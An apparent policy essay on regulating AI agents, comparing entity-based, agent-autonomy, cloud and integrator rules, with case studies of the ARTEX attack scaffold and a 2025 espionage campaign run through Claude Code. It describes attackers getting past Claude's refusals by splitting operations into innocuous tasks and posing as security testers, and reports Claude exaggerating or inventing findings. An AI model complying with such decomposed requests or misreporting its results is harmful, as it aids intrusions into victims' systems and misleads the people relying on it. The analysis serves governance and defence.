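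In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht opposes regulating AI through its products. The abilities that make a model a good tutor also make it useful to a criminal, and a regulator that looks at one kind of harm at a time cannot weigh that harm against benefits elsewhere. Product rules also miss models that companies use only internally. Leicht would instead regulate the inputs to AI, including the companies that build it, and accepts that this means tolerating some preventable harm. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, comes close to the opposite view, finding rules for domestic applications broadly feasible but limits on frontier development worldwide very hard to verify.

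Leicht's objection is strong against a law that covers every use of AI, but weaker against a duty that covers only agents that break into networks. This is because the benefits and harms of those agents both fall within computer security, so a regulator can compare them.

Rules for models bind few companies. They also suited a period when progress came mainly from larger training runs. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators could follow scarce chips and energy to see who was scaling up, and could roughly predict what the next model would do. Both become harder as more of the progress comes from other sources.

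In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose applying the rules to the company. Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, which American law regulates partly by size because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drugs, by contrast, don't usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

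Under entity-based regulation, no one has to decide whether an old model in a new scaffold counts as a new model. Someone must decide this if developers have to file a report with each new model, and SB 53 leaves large developers to set their own criteria. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any model or system it trains, stores or uses. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability. Connecting a model to a debugger could require disclosure, whether or not the company called the result a new model.

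The company's duties could also cover risks that no single model creates. In one example, a developer has a powerful agent with no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such information. Tests of either one alone might look reassuring, although the two together could be dangerous.

A company might try to stay below the spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to see through such arrangements, and that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, whose developers spend far less. They answer that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for how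 to regulate everyone else, though they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

A start-up like AISLE would almost certainly fall below a billion-dollar threshold, which is a serious gap if the danger comes from a good scaffold around a cheap model. Goemans and colleagues see entity governance as a foundation for other measures. They add that licensing could protect established companies from competition and that internal safety procedures can turn into box-ticking.

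The American government may adopt a version of this approach. According to Lawfare, officials are considering a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. A government agency would supervise it, and companies could appeal to that agency and then to a federal court. Critics worry that the industry would capture the body or that its rules would be stifling.

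### Limiting what an agent may do alone

Agent governance covers what people delegate to agents and how agents interact with each other. Goemans and colleagues include in it limits on what an agent can access, a unique identifier for each agent, and common protocols for agents to communicate. These measures could help a bank trace a mistaken payment to the agent that made it and the customer who sent it. They would help less against a criminal, who has no reason to give an agent an honest identifier.

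*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes, more specifically, that regulators judge agents by how far they operate autonomously. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, worries mainly about human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes caused by agents that plan far ahead. Like Toby Ord, Osogami thinks training compute doesn't measure what agents gain from inference.

Osogami thinks inference compute would be hard to define, though it might seem the obvious replacement. An agent can save the results of its reasoning for itself or another agent to use later, so it isn't clear where one run ends. Several people can also run the same agent at once, each on a modest compute budget. This makes it more likely that one copy will find an excellent solution, but also that one will find a harmful shortcut.

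Osogami would count actions instead. In the simplest version, if experience shows that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions has very low risk, then sequences of T actions should have low risk, and an agent may take T actions in a row by itself. If agents have worked safely through sequences of 99 actions, a regulator could allow 100. Allowing 101 would require new evidence that sequences of 100 have very low risk, since the argument only established that their risk was low. Counting actions is also practical because an agent can observe its own actions, while a rule about their effects would need someone to observe those effects in the outside world.

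But the number of actions can be a bad measure of harm. A coding agent can run a program containing thousands of commands as a single action, and a single command can delete a database. Osogami replies that developers can easily identify and exclude individually harmful actions, and that short combinations of actions are not much riskier. This is convincing for an agent that can only book, cancel and send messages, but much less so for one that writes and runs its own code, because nobody can list all the programs it might write.

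### Cloud providers and toolmakers

Cloud governance targets the companies whose computers run the models. Goemans and colleagues discuss having these companies verify their customers' identities, scan for signs of particular kinds of misuse, such as work on pathogens, and look for unusual computing patterns. They think the checks would be most useful together. For example, if a filter flagged dangerous content just as a customer's computing use jumped, the provider might examine selected records, unless the customer was a verified user with a legitimate purpose.

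The legal and technical obstacles are large. Identity checks may conflict with privacy rules, and a provider that only rents out machines often can't see what its customers run on them. The amount of computing may also be too small to notice. The 100-million-token attempt calculated earlier takes about 1.4 × 10^19 operations. One chip doing 150 trillion operations a second, the speed in the European Commission's example, would finish in about 26 hours. At a tenth of that speed, it would take eleven days, which would look like ordinary business use.

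Goemans and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and don't claim that cloud monitoring is ready. They argue that governments that wait until model-level rules have clearly failed will have no alternative prepared. That is a good reason to study cloud checks, but not yet to require them.

Controls on toolmakers work best when the tool produces something physical. Someone who has designed a dangerous stretch of DNA needs a company to make it, and that company can check the order without knowing which model or design program the buyer used. The US government's AI Action Plan tells federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen orders properly. This gives suppliers a reason to screen, but a privately funded buyer can look for one that doesn't.

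Software is much harder to control, as ARTEX shows. ARTEX is a free scaffold that directs several AI agents through the stages of a computer break-in. It comes without a model, so users connect one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the tool's developer published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and that criminals and other attackers were using it by August.

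The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October and denied responsibility for the attacks, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. The withdrawal did not stop the program from spreading. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, spoke to several people who were still distributing it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of these belong to researchers and security testers, so the count overstates the number of attackers.

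A licence requirement before publication might have stopped ARTEX, but it would also have covered the tools that security testers use every day, and an author in another country could have ignored it. A paid version, ARTEX PRO, is an easier target because it has a seller and customers.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) reports that the group attacked about 30 targets and succeeded in a handful of cases.

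The attackers had built their own scaffold around Claude Code. It divided each operation into small technical jobs, gave them to separate copies of Claude and kept track of the results. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Each job looked legitimate, and Claude lacked the context that would have revealed the larger plan. Narayanan and Kapoor had described the same problem with phishing emails.

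For its other tools, the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that security testers already use, and its own programming went mainly into connecting them to Claude. Those programs did tasks such as scanning networks and cracking passwords, and people could have used them without AI. Claude chose what to try next, wrote attack code and sorted stolen data by its value to the attackers, often faster than any human team could have.

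Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. That figure measures the share of work, so it doesn't show how much of the capability belonged to the model. Without the scaffold, Claude might have refused the job or lost track of it. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its results.

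Most of the possible rules would have applied to Anthropic, which trained the model, sold Claude Code and ran the service. The attackers talked their way around Claude's trained refusals, but account monitoring eventually worked. Over ten days of investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations where appropriate. A rule for the deployed service or the company could have required this monitoring and response, but a rule that covered only testing before release would not have.

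None of the targets would have reached the attackers themselves well. They didn't provide their scaffold to anyone else, so a duty on system providers would not have covered it, and a state-backed group was unlikely to register it voluntarily. A limit on unsupervised actions would have done little because the attackers were already approving the main steps themselves. Restricting the open-source tools would mostly have hurt the defenders who rely on them.

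### Cheap open models and resold access

Anthropic could stop the campaign only because the attackers used a model on its servers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had earlier forecast that most groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models instead of building advanced ones themselves. On 24 November 2026, it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

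The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) concerns scaffolds such as ARTEX, which were mostly designed to test defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's finding that attackers use these scaffolds with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to a model that runs on a company's servers, without the company's permission.

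The NCSC found that the attackers exploited only known weaknesses, and that the tools their agents used gave them no new capability. It still described an uplift, because the agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run. A capability threshold based only on whether AI lets people do something new could miss this improvement, but a test of what a particular attacker can achieve in a given time would detect it.

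The models in these attacks need not be the best available. The most common models on the attackers' copies of ARTEX that investigators examined were from DeepSeek's Flash family, which the FBI describes as capable, fairly cheap and without visible safeguards when users present the work as security testing. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave only rudimentary instructions and the agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said the attacker trusted that the harness and the model's training data would be enough.

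If an attacker uses a model through a reseller, the developer can still identify the reseller's account by its unusual traffic, filter its requests and close it, although an identity check would reveal the reseller and not the attacker. Once an attacker has downloaded a model, the developer has no further control over it. A cloud provider could in theory notice if the attacker rents computers to run the model, but an attacker with suitable hardware doesn't need to rent them.

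The remaining actors are the organisations under attack. The NCSC says good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that current scaffolds are noisy enough to detect easily, though later ones may be quieter. Goemans and colleagues call measures that help society withstand attacks "societal resilience", and treat them as a complement to regulation. Better defences work against any combination of model and scaffold, but they require action from thousands of organisations, many of which have left known weaknesses unfixed for years.

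### Binding only the integrators that add danger

Goemans and colleagues favour a compromise between binding a few model developers and binding thousands of integrators, most of whom add no danger. It would cover only integrators whose systems are far more capable than the base model, especially in coding, AI research and cybersecurity.

Measuring that difference requires a baseline, and a model without any scaffold can do very little. A regulator could use the best result from the developer's own published tests, since the developer's safety assessment should already cover abilities up to that level. The figures in the following example are invented. Suppose extra safeguards become necessary when a system can take over a test network in 50% of attempts.

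| Integrator's product | Developer's best result | Integrator's result | Who has to add safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant-booking agent | 10% | 10% | Nobody |
| Hacking agent on a weak model | 1% | 12% | Nobody yet |
| Hacking agent on a stronger model | 10% | 60% | The integrator |
| Hacking agent on a leading model | 70% | 75% | The developer already has to, and the integrator must not remove them |

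The size of the gain is a poor trigger for binding integrators. The agent on the weak model scores twelve times the developer's best result but remains far below the threshold. The agent on the leading model adds only five points, yet it is the most dangerous product in the table. A better rule would bind an integrator when its system crosses a threshold that the developer's tests did not reach. This rule would depend on developers publishing their test conditions, which several leading companies did not do in 2025.

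Someone still has to produce the integrator's figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous abilities trigger regulation, companies have a reason not to look for them. An integrator could escape this rule by never testing its product. A regulator could prevent that by deciding who must test based on a product's purpose, and what safeguards they need based on the results. Companies that sell agents for finding software flaws or designing biological molecules would have to test, while the maker of the booking agent would not.

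Many of these companies would be easy to find. AISLE and XBOW publish their results to attract customers, and public leaderboards show which coding agents do unusually well. A developer that runs its own model can see which customers use it heavily for hacking, though it can't see this when others run the model from published weights. General-purpose agents are harder cases because their makers can truthfully say the agents weren't designed for hacking. A regulator could require tests once such an agent had enough users or scored highly enough on public coding benchmarks.

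Free scaffolds would remain a problem even if regulators noticed them quickly. ARTEX drew public attention, gaining an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 "stars" (bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub within ten weeks. But attackers were using it within weeks of its release, which would have left regulators little time to test it, contact its author and prevent copying.

The rule would therefore mainly affect commercial products. It could require their providers to check customers and keep records, so that an unskilled attacker couldn't subscribe to the best hacking agent on the market. But most of the companies it covered would be selling to defenders. If each new tool or model meant weeks of retesting, defenders would have to wait for improvements that attackers with their own scaffolds could use immediately. A short standard test for routine updates, with a full assessment only when the score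 approached the threshold, would reduce that disadvantage.
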